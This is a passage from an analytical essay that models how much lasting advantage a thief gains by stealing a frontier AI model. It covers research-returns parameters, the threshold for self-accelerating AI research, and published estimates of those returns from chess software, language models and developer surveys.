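| 3 | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

In practice, the thief's own models would probably catch up with the stolen one gradually, so the multiplier would decline towards 1 and the gain would still fade, but more smoothly. To keep a lasting gain, the thief would need permanently more research effort than it would have had without the theft. That could happen if its early success attracted investment it would never otherwise have received.

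Getting a model two years early does not leave the thief two years ahead for good, because the theft brings forward only the arrival of that one model. The thief's chips and staff still grow on their original schedule. The two-year lead would last if everything in the thief's research programme moved forward by two years.

### From copies to effective researchers

So far we have taken m as given. To estimate it for a real theft, we need to compare how much research the copies would do with how much the thief already does, and the number of copies is only part of that comparison.

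The number of virtual researchers a thief can run depends on its inference compute. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the world's stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. A thief with 1% of those chips could run 100,000. The estimate assumes software as capable and efficient as the human brain, which they take to need about 10^15 computations per second.

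Today's models are far from meeting that condition. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) calculates that OpenAI has enough inference compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's answer to whether AI can automate AI research and development was "not yet".

The range of tasks a stolen model can perform matters more if the model is frozen than if it improves. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, distinguishes two ways automation can advance. Developers can supply more digital workers for tasks AI already performs, or increase the share of tasks AI can perform. A thief with a frozen model can only supply more workers. If the thief's staff still have to do a tenth of the work, they can spend all their time on that tenth, but research effort rises at most tenfold, however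 many copies of the model do the rest (own calculation).

Quality is harder to convert into a headcount. Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting effective AI researchers as K·C^γ, where K is inference compute, C is the capability of the model and γ is the weight of quality relative to quantity. Older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 when C is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for comparing AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on this index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. By this formula, a thief with the older model would need about 11 to 120 times as much inference compute to match a workforce of the newer one (own calculation). This estimate may be too low, because the formula assumes that enough copies can make up for any lack of ability. Since C is constant for a frozen model, its effective workforce can grow only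 as fast as the thief's inference compute.

Speeding up research can help the thief more than adding researchers. If the whole research process, including experiments, ran ten times as fast, the thief would initially make discoveries at ten times the old rate. Ten times as many researchers working at the old pace would match this only if λ were 1. If λ is 0.5, they would make discoveries only 3.2 times as fast, and the thief would need a hundred times as many researchers to match the tenfold speedup (own calculation). In practice, experiments don't speed up just because the researchers think faster, so a model's working speed overstates how much faster the whole process would run.

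The main reason for a λ below 1 is duplication, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. Klüppel and Knott found it in their data, though they didn't find that ideas were getting harder to discover. Duplication could be worse among copies of one model than among people, because copies with the same weights are likely to have similar ideas and overlook the same things. Trammell and Korinek think λ could instead be higher for AI, because human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas a developer can build larger AI systems whose parts work closely together. They compare judging AI research by the human record to estimating the benefits of a larger population while assuming that everyone must live on a separate farm. This argument applies less to a thief with a frozen model than to a developer, because the thief can connect its copies well but can't make the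 model itself larger.

A lower λ reduces the initial jump in growth and, if β stays the same, the eventual gain in software. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, a tenfold workforce eventually yields a gain of 3.2 times instead of 10 times. If β is also 0.5, r remains 1 and the gain still tends towards 10 times, but more slowly. It reaches 3.7 times after one year and 7.5 times after three, compared with 7 and 9.7 times when λ and β are both 1 (own calculation).

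A frozen model might also soon find most of the improvements within its ability, after which its copies would contribute less even if their number kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI agents left to optimise algorithms on their own may quickly reach diminishing returns.

Developers' reports about their own use of AI suggest that many copies have so far sped up research only a little. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times faster at the start of that year and 1.6 times faster a few months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite a figure of about 4 times from Anthropic's staff, which they consider very likely an overestimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share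 of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but nobody has reported a rise in research output close to that. The comparison is loose, because the share may have started out tiny, but it shows that the quantity of AI labour can be a poor guide to its effect.

None of these models could automate research, and one that could would presumably do better, but the figures are useful as a rough guide to scale. In the worked example, a permanent multiplier of 1.6 would put the thief five months ahead for good, and a multiplier of 4 about 15 months ahead (own calculation).

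### Very large multipliers

If copying a model is so easy, m might be a thousand, and the difference between a level effect and a growth-rate effect may seem to matter little in practice. With λ = β = 1 and research effort tripling, multiplying the workforce by a thousand would raise the thief's software level to 2,001 after one year instead of 3. An owner facing a gain that large would hardly be reassured that the thief's growth rate would eventually return to normal.

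For these numbers, the objection is sound. But such a gain takes much more than copies. If r is one third, a thousandfold workforce eventually makes the thief's software only ten times better. If the copies can't do every task, the multiplier may never get near a thousand. A similar limit applies to the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half the compute and the copies can improve only one of them, even cutting its compute use to zero would only double A.

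Progress could also have a maximum pace, as some second-wave models assume. Trammell and Korinek suggest that such a limit might arise because some experiments have to run one after another. Suppose the thief's software level now triples every year and could rise at most ninefold a year. In a simple version of such a model, with research effort tripling annually, even an unlimited number of copies would leave the thief's software only four times better than without the theft (own calculation). The gain stays small, even though this version has no rising difficulty, because the thief's growing research effort would have brought its progress close to the limit within a few years anyway.

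There may also be a limit to how efficient software can make training. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes the distance to this limit among the main parameters of its model, separately from the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. An enormous workforce would reach the limit sooner than a smaller one. The thief's gain would then shrink as the no-theft path approached the same limit.

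The distinction between level effects and growth-rate effects blurs when β is close to 0. Groth explains that the level effect of a larger workforce grows as β falls and becomes a growth-rate effect at β = 0. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, a tenfold workforce would eventually multiply the software level by ten billion (own calculation), and a planner could treat that as permanently faster growth. Groth tentatively thinks this approximation would usually work well only if β were closer to 0 than the evidence supports.

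A very large m also doesn't make the gain last longer if the thief would have built a comparable model itself. Take a thousandfold multiplier that the theft brings forward by two years, with λ = β = 1 again. At the end of the two years, the thief's software level is 889 times what it would have been without the theft. One year later, when the thief would have had its own model for a year, the gain is down to 1.4 times, and the year after that to 1.1 times (own calculation). The last two figures are almost the same as for a tenfold multiplier. A stronger model gives the thief a far larger gain at first, but it speeds up the no-theft path by just as much once the thief would have had its own.

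## When does the stolen model's contribution feed on itself?

A thief that builds its copies' discoveries into the copies themselves has a workforce that improves as it works. To isolate this feedback, suppose that AI does all of the thief's research and that the thief never gets more compute. Its research effort is then

R = K · A

K is the fixed stock of compute that runs the copies, and A is still the software level. Doubling A gives the thief twice as much research from the same chips, because each copy either needs half the compute or does better work. Putting this into the research equation gives

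dA/dt = θ · (K·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = θ · K^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives

growth rate of A = θ · K^λ · A^(λ−β)

Ord makes the same substitution in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had used the idea by 1985.

Each doubling of A now has two effects on the growth rate. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the flow of discoveries by 2^λ, and it makes further percentage gains 2^β times harder. If λ is smaller than β, so r is below 1, the added difficulty outweighs the added labour and progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, which is the feedback threshold in this simple case, the two effects cancel and A grows at a constant rate. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

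### What happens to the thief's gain

Suppose the thief would have built an equally good model later, and that by then the stolen copies have made the thief's software twice as good as it would otherwise have been. From that point, the equation is the same with or without the theft, and only the starting level differs.

Since compute is fixed, growth depends only on A. The no-theft path later reaches every level of A that the theft path has reached, and grows at the same speed there, so the thief stays ahead of its no-theft path by a fixed amount of time (own calculation). With a frozen model, this lead shrank because the thief's chips and staff kept growing on their original schedule, but here no input grows on such a schedule.

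The value of the fixed lead in time depends on r. Suppose λ = 0.6 and the twofold gain equals four months of progress. By the time the no-theft path has improved a thousandfold, the gain has shrunk to 1.2 times if r is 0.75, stayed at 2 times if r is 1, and grown to 4.2 times if r is 1.2 (own calculation). So the same theft produces a fading gain if r is below 1, a level effect if r is exactly 1, and a growth-rate effect if r is above 1.

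Below the threshold, feedback still slows the fading of the gain. With the same β but a frozen workforce of constant size, less than 0.5% of the gain would remain after a thousandfold improvement, compared with 20% here (own calculation).

### Passing the threshold need not be sudden

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6, an r of 0.75 means β is 0.8, so each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. An r of 1.2 means β is 0.5, so each doubling takes 0.93 times as long. The table shows how many doublings the thief completes if the first takes four months (own calculations).

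| Years of feedback | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 9 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 12 | 23.5 |

The three cases are still close together after one year, but after four years the software has improved about 170-fold in the slowest case and more than ten-million-fold in the fastest.

In the r = 1.2 column, the doubling times add up to 4 / (1 − 0.933), or about 60 months, so under the equation the thief's software level reaches infinity after about five years. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this. The usual view is that such an equation describes part of the path well and then breaks down, for instance because software approaches an upper limit.

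Whether and when A reaches infinity also depends on the exact form of the equation. Ord shows that if dA/dt were proportional to A·log(A), A would outgrow every exponential but never reach infinity. The equation also assumes that a discovery improves the researchers as soon as they make it, but the thief first has to test the idea, train it into a model and put that model to work. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and shows that A can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. In the r = 1.2 case, doublings take two months by the middle of the third year and two weeks by the middle of the fifth. A developer that needs several months to produce a new model would fall behind this schedule well before the date when A is supposed to reach infinity.

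### Eth and Davidson's argument

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use this threshold to argue that AI progress could speed up by itself without any new hardware. Their argument comes down to five premises:

1. AI systems become able to do all the work of improving AI software.
2. A developer can run these systems in large numbers on compute that it already has.
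3. Better software makes this workforce larger or more capable on the same compute.
4. Each doubling of cumulative research effort yields more than one doubling of the software level, so r is above 1.
5. Nothing else that research needs, such as compute for experiments or time to train new models, slows progress enough to cancel the effect.

If all five conditions hold, each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs, and progress accelerates until the software nears its limits.

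The existence of the loop is the least controversial part. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. But a loop can be too weak to sustain acceleration. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even full automation of research needn't do so if ideas get harder to find or some input runs short. Much therefore depends on whether r is above 1, and estimates fall on both sides.

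Stealing a model that automates AI research satisfies only the first premise for the thief. The thief still needs its own chips and experiments, and it has to build the discoveries into the workforce itself. How hard improvements are to find depends largely on the nature of software, so the difficulty is similar for the thief and the owner, although a thief that starts further back has easier discoveries left to make.

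### When research responds less than one for one

R = K·A assumes that a 1% better software level always yields 1% more research. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with two quantities that a developer could measure. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress speeds up with compute and human labour held fixed, is

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software level) > 1

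Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better software makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and r measures how much that effort improves software. If R = K·A, a 1% rise in A raises R by 1%, so the first two elasticities multiply to 1, whatever their separate values, and the condition reduces to r > 1. If a 1% rise in A added only 0.5% to research effort, r would have to be above 2.

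Measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and taking r to be 1, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. Even the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported is only about 9% a point when spread over the gains since early 2025. At 9%, the two elasticities multiply to about 0.6, so r would have to be around 1.8 for acceleration to sustain itself (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough but seems to be strengthening. These estimates are for models that assist human researchers, and a model that replaced them could have a much stronger effect.

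Research consists of many kinds of task, and a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the response of research effort to better software into two parts: efficiency, where AI becomes cheaper on tasks it already performs, and capability, where AI takes on tasks that only people could do before.

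The feedback can't keep going if the copies only become more efficient or only take on more tasks. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research effort can rise at most tenfold, as with a frozen model, however little compute each copy needs. Tadepalli's calibration allows some substitution between tasks, which raises the ceiling to about 370-fold (own calculation). As the thief approaches either ceiling, further efficiency gains add less and less research, and the feedback weakens. If the copies instead take on ever more tasks but never need less compute, the thief spreads the same compute over more tasks, and its total research effort soon stops rising.

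Tadepalli therefore has two thresholds, and the slower kind of improvement determines whether acceleration lasts. On recent data, efficiency is more likely to be the slower one. This means growth can rise for a while without sustaining itself. For example, cheaper copies could bring the thief several quick doublings before the tasks that the copies can't do limit further growth.

R = K·A may also be too pessimistic. Ord observes that better software only adds labour in this equation, which therefore describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. A developer could also use its research to make the models more intelligent, and Ord presumes that the best strategy combines more labour with more intelligence. He therefore treats the equation as something of a lower bound, though only for a developer whose AI can already do the research as well as people can.

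### Why the same model can be above the threshold for the owner and below it for the thief

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) attributes the threshold to the whole system that produces new AI, including staff, computers, testing procedures and the people who put new models into use. Which side of the threshold a developer is on therefore depends on more than the weights, and two organisations running identical copies of a model can get very different amounts of feedback from them.

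Burtsev's measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, which counts how many new infections each case causes:

R_AI = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. χ, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the share of the potential gain that gets through the development process into the next system. If R_AI is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effect dies away.

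When R = K·A, a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R_AI equals χ times r (own calculation). If r is 1.2, the thief needs a χ above 0.83 for R_AI to exceed 1. An owner that builds 90% of the potential gain into its next model would pass this threshold, but a thief that builds in 70% would not.

Burtsev notes that a developer can achieve high closure even with many human researchers, if they evaluate and adopt the AI's ideas efficiently. A highly automated operation can have low closure if its ideas fail in testing or never reach a new model. Failing to get ideas into a new model is a particular danger for a thief whose staff have never trained a model as good as the one they stole.

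Training a new model improves the thief's AI researchers only if the new model is better than the stolen one. Cunningham and colleagues assume that capability depends on the software level multiplied by training compute. Suppose the owner trained the model with software four times as good as the thief's and ten times as much training compute as the thief has. The thief must then improve its software 40-fold before a model it trains from scratch matches the stolen one. Until then, its best researchers are still copies of the stolen model, and the workforce is frozen. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and a first software doubling that takes four months, the 40-fold improvement would take more than four years (own calculation). In this example r is 1.2, above the threshold, but the thief gets none of the feedback during those years.

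Some discoveries could feed back into research almost immediately if the thief used them to improve the stolen model directly. The thief can train the weights further, which avoids repeating the owner's most expensive training run, or write software that runs the copies more cheaply. But further training takes skills that don't come with the weights, and cheaper copies are no better at research than the model the thief stole.

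Delay matters even after the thief can build successors. Burtsev calculates that the growth rate of a small lead can't exceed the natural logarithm of R_AI divided by the time an improvement takes to produce better research, however much research a developer does. With an R_AI of 1.2 and a six-month delay, a 5% lead takes at least 1.9 years to reach 10%. If the thief's delay is a year, it takes at least 3.8 years (own calculation).

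In Burtsev's basic model, more compute or more staff speeds up progress but doesn't change which side of the threshold the developer is on. The same is true in the equation above, because K multiplies the growth rate but doesn't appear in the exponent λ − β. A thief with a huge data centre could therefore make rapid progress below the threshold, while one with few chips could progress slowly despite being above it. Burtsev concludes that fast improvement is not evidence of self-amplification, and that measuring self-amplification would require comparing research productivity across several generations of models.

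Burtsev's simulations show how much even a weak or short-lived feedback loop could speed up progress. Without feedback, the simulated developer takes 24 years to reach artificial general intelligence, which Burtsev places halfway up the capability scale. With feedback that never pushes R_AI above the threshold of 1, it takes about 21 years. In another run, R_AI rises slightly above 1 and drops back well before the developer reaches artificial general intelligence, and the developer takes only about 13 years. The specific times mean little, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback and Burtsev chose values to illustrate different outcomes. The lead from the short episode, which Burtsev calls durable, lasts for decades in the simulation, but it would eventually fade because every run approaches the same fixed ceiling.

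Burtsev also simulates several developers that learn from one another. A group can be above the threshold even though each member is below it, because one developer's improvement helps a second, whose work then helps the first. Theft doesn't create such a loop, since the owner learns nothing from what the thief does next. If the owner and the thief are each below the threshold, repeated thefts leave both there (own calculation). If the owner is above it, a thief that steals each new model accelerates along with the owner, but only until the thefts stop.

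### Temporary spurts

Even a thief that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be much better at improving some parts of model development than others, and show that this could cause growth spurts. If AI can improve only one of two necessary processes, the other accounts for a growing share of the total cost as the first gets cheaper, so each further improvement lowers the total by less.

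The acceleration can end long before efficiency reaches its limit. Suppose AI can improve a process that uses 99% of the compute, with the same λ of 0.6 and β of 0.5. The remaining 1% limits the total gain to a factor of 100. Overall progress accelerates only until efficiency has risen about sixfold, then slows. If the process used only 90% of the compute, overall progress would never accelerate, even though r is 1.2 (own calculation).

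Some processes also have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already uses half of the chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. The thief would probably have the stolen copies work on making themselves run faster as one of their first jobs, so the thief's early progress could be a poor guide to its later progress.

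A spurt might also not improve the abilities the thief wants. The loop needs only the capabilities that help with algorithms research, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that these would improve rapidly while others lag for lack of suitable data. A state that stole a model for intelligence work might then train models far more efficiently without getting one that is much better at intelligence analysis.

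If the thief would later have built a comparable model itself, its gain would again fade, because it would have gone through the same spurt without the theft. To prolong the gain, the thief would have to improve the part of the work that its copies can't improve. Burtsev expects that a new architecture or training method could allow further progress and start another spurt, so a developer might go through several spurts separated by slower periods. If the thief's copies can't find the next architecture or method, the thief depends on its own scientists to find it, or on what it can learn or steal from others.

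## Are the returns to AI software research high enough?

When AI does all of the research on fixed compute, progress accelerates if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Published central estimates of r run from about 0.8 to 1.9, and most have ranges that include 1, so it's unclear whether a thief's progress would accelerate. The evidence does show which measurements the answer depends on, but some of them exist only inside the companies a thief might steal from.

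### Measuring r

Nobody can directly observe how much harder each improvement is to find than the last, so researchers rearrange the long-run growth formula to estimate r. If software grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if a field's efficiency doubles every year and its research effort doubles every two years, r is 2.

This works only near balanced growth. Because the growth rate of A is θ · R^λ / A^β, it changes over time as follows:

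proportional change in the growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of R − β × growth rate of A

If growth is steady, the left side is zero, and dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort gives λ/β, which is r. Otherwise, the division gives a different number. Suppose r is 1, and a developer that used to double its research effort every year starts tripling it. At first its software still only doubles each year, so the calculation gives 0.63 (own calculation). After a sudden jump in effort, the calculation overestimates r instead, because software grows unusually fast for a while.

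Cunningham and colleagues think balanced growth reasonably describes past AI progress, which has been fairly smooth. They don't expect it to hold if AI begins to speed up research substantially, which is the situation a thief would be in.

### From chess programs to language models

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways of estimating the research equation. The simplest divides one growth rate by another. The second is a regression, and the third is a statistical model that allows for random fluctuations. The fourth adds prior beliefs about plausible values to that model, which helps when data are scarce. The paper applies these methods to US productivity, computer chess and several other areas of software.

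Progress in chess software is unusually well documented, because developers updated the open-source program Stockfish frequently between 2013 and 2024. Its software level is easy to define as how much less computing power a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Progress was uneven, with a big jump in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks. According to Tadepalli, the resulting estimate of r is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is below 1 but not by enough to rule out a value slightly above it.

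Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that research effort is hard to measure. For chess, one could count only the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group often grows much faster, which makes r look lower. They also report that often no measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Research effort surely matters, but if its effect is barely detectable in the data, an estimate of r that depends on that effect can't be precise.

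In 2025, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster. Tadepalli gives their range for the ratio of the two rates as 1 to 4.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) counted the authors who had published in each of three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the average values behind these estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which would make software progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies discoveries by about 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, reaching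 that speed would take about 3.7 years (own calculation).

Davidson and Houlden lower the r implied by historical evidence because extra researchers achieve less when compute for experiments is fixed, and raise it because AI researchers become smarter as well as more numerous. Their r is λα/β, where α is the weight of thinking, as opposed to experiment compute, in research effort. They settle on a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and put the chance that progress accelerates after full automation at about 60%. That probability follows from the range, because they spread their belief evenly over it on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of the range on that scale is above 1 (own calculation).

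They also assume that r falls by the same amount each time software improves twofold, reaching zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is a ten-billion-fold improvement away, r drops below 1 after software has improved about 46-fold (own calculation). So if r starts only slightly above 1, the thief's progress accelerates only briefly.

The newest estimate, from October 2026, is Tadepalli's, which has separate thresholds for efficiency and capability. For efficiency, the estimate is again a ratio of growth rates. AI's efficiency at a fixed level of performance grows by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale (about 2.5-fold), and the staff of leading developers grows by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). Dividing the first by the second gives 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

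The capability estimate starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute. He combines this with data on how long research-like tasks take, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure comes from a curve fitted to only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the kind that matters most for research.

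When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
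| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none listed | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Past progress, adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Six rows leaning towards a value above 1 are weaker evidence than they look, because the later work draws on the earlier data.

For a thief, the width of these ranges matters more than the central values. In the earlier example, full automation has given the thief a twofold gain over its no-theft path, and λ is 0.6. By the time the no-theft path has improved a thousandfold, the gain is 2.5 times if r is 1.07, but less than 1% if r is 0.45. If r is 2.52, the thief's software has already reached infinity under the equation, which in practice means it has reached whatever limit exists (own calculation). Tadepalli's interval for r therefore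 includes both a gain that disappears and one that keeps growing until the software can't improve further.

### Does better AI add enough research effort?

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the more general condition from the previous section, which multiplies r by how strongly capability responds to software and by how strongly research effort responds to capability.

Their r is 1, as in the earlier examples. They get threefold annual growth in research effort by averaging the growth of staff and of compute, weighting each by its share of research spending. Staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

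They estimate how capability responds to software from the relationship between a model's training compute and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that doubling the software level helps as much as doubling the compute. Their calculation treats capability as the exponential of the index, so an elasticity of 6.5 means that each doubling of the software level adds about 4.5 points to the index (own calculation).

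With r at 1, the condition becomes 6.5 × (response of research effort) > 1, so each index point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. They treat the whole gain as having arrived since early 2025, because studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI in software engineering by then. The index rose 16 points over the same period, so the response averaged about 9% a point. For the average to reach 15%, research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold (own calculation).

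They call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. It comes from employees' reports about themselves, and the smaller gains in METR's wider survey come to only about 2% to 4% a point (own calculation). It also measures how much faster people do their tasks, and people are only one input to research. In one estimate they cite, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If human work has a weight of a third in research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% a point (own calculation).

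However, 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have been worth more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold (own calculation). Their conclusion that the feedback is still too weak therefore depends on when the gains came, which the survey doesn't show.

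Spending offers another way to estimate the response. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, the response equals γ, the weight of quality relative to quantity, times the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. With γ at 0.3, a developer would reach the threshold by spending just over half of its research budget on running them. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would fall slightly short (own calculation). No developer publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. A low share would fit the view that developers are below the threshold today, and would mean that they could get closer by shifting more of the research to AI.

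### What the developers report

AI is quickly taking over research work, according to the developers' own figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. OpenAI reports that its staff use AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code.

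The 26% figure covers 378 categories of work, which Anthropic weighted by the staff time spent on each. If AI takes over 26% of the work and staff spread themselves over the remaining 74%, they get through about a third more than when AI did 1%, which roughly measures the increase in research effort. Claude models gained about a point a month on the Epoch index over the period Cunningham and colleagues examined. If that pace held from March to August, research effort rose by about 6% per point (own calculation). This is well below 15%, but it leaves out any benefit from AI doing the work better than people did, or doing work that nobody had time for.

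All of these figures come from the developers, who sell the models. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how far each category was automated, and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or apply them to another organisation.

Code volume is an even weaker measure of research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, twice the productivity gain its staff claimed. Anthropic's measurements of research judgement show a smaller change. Cunningham and colleagues describe its comparison of people's and Claude's choices about what to do next in a research project. The newer Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

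None of the developers has published a measurement of how much faster its software improves because of AI, which is what matters most here. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, concludes that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. It cites Cunningham and colleagues for this, so its conclusion isn't an independent estimate.

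### How fast does software really improve?

The numerator of r is uncertain enough to reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of annual software progress. The table shows what each would imply if research effort triples every year (own calculations).

| Annual improvement in software | What the estimate covers | r | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
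| 1.5× | Initial training, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5× | Initial training, frontier-scale models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× | Initial training, language models to 2023 | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | All AI software (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | All AI software (Ho, 2026) | 2.1 | 7% |

If software improves tenfold a year, the 9% derived from Anthropic's survey is already enough. One reason to favour the higher figures is that they include later stages of training and better tools for using a finished model, which most estimates of r ignore. But developers' compute use since 2024 is poorly documented, so outsiders can't check these figures well.

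The lower figures reflect a different problem, which is that most of the measured gain in efficiency depends on how much compute a developer uses. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) rebuilt older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from innovations that work better with more compute. If only the 2.6-fold gain counts, efficiency improved by less than 10% a year, and with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth r is about 0.1 (own calculation). Tadepalli weights this estimate at one sixth, and finds that uncertainty about efficiency progress affects his result more than all the other inputs combined.

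An r of 0.1 is probably too low. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found so many innovations suited to large scale because they were planning for large scale. Researchers who expected compute to stay fixed might have looked for other improvements and found them. But past estimates of r include some gains that were possible only because compute was growing, so they probably overstate r for a developer whose compute isn't growing.

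Better data may also explain part of the measured progress, and Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that it explains most of it. If much of the progress came from paying for data, that spending belongs in the denominator of r along with staff and compute, but there are hardly any figures for it. Leaving it out makes r too high if spending on data grew faster than the other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering the text used in initial training to bring a one-time gain, while AI could help produce more of the data used in later stages.

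### Which research effort counts?

The denominator, growth in research effort, is no easier to measure. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading developers, but mentions other possibilities. Counting experiment compute as a research input raises the growth of effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lowers r to 0.8. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose numbers grow by only about 23% a year, raises r to about 4.4 (own calculations). There is a case for each choice, including the sector-wide count, since leading developers also use discoveries made elsewhere. Tadepalli's figures also cover different periods, with the staff figures starting in late 2022 and some of the efficiency figures going back to 2012.

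These calculations largely leave out inference compute. OpenAI has increased the share of its research compute used for internal coding 100-fold, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues leave this increase out, partly because their figure for software progress predates it. Dividing that older rate of progress by the new growth rate of effort would make r look too low.

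Even a perfect estimate from past data would describe only human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues can apply it to AI only by assuming that people, AI and experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort, and that a given increase in this quantity has the same effect whatever its source. This assumption could overstate or understate the effect of adding AI researchers. Enormous numbers of them may reach a maximum pace of progress that human teams never approached, and economists have tested the research equation mostly on technologies that improve by a few percent a year. But a model with better judgement than any human researcher could find improvements that no number of ordinary researchers would, and Tadepalli says that his model leaves out an explosion driven by such judgement.

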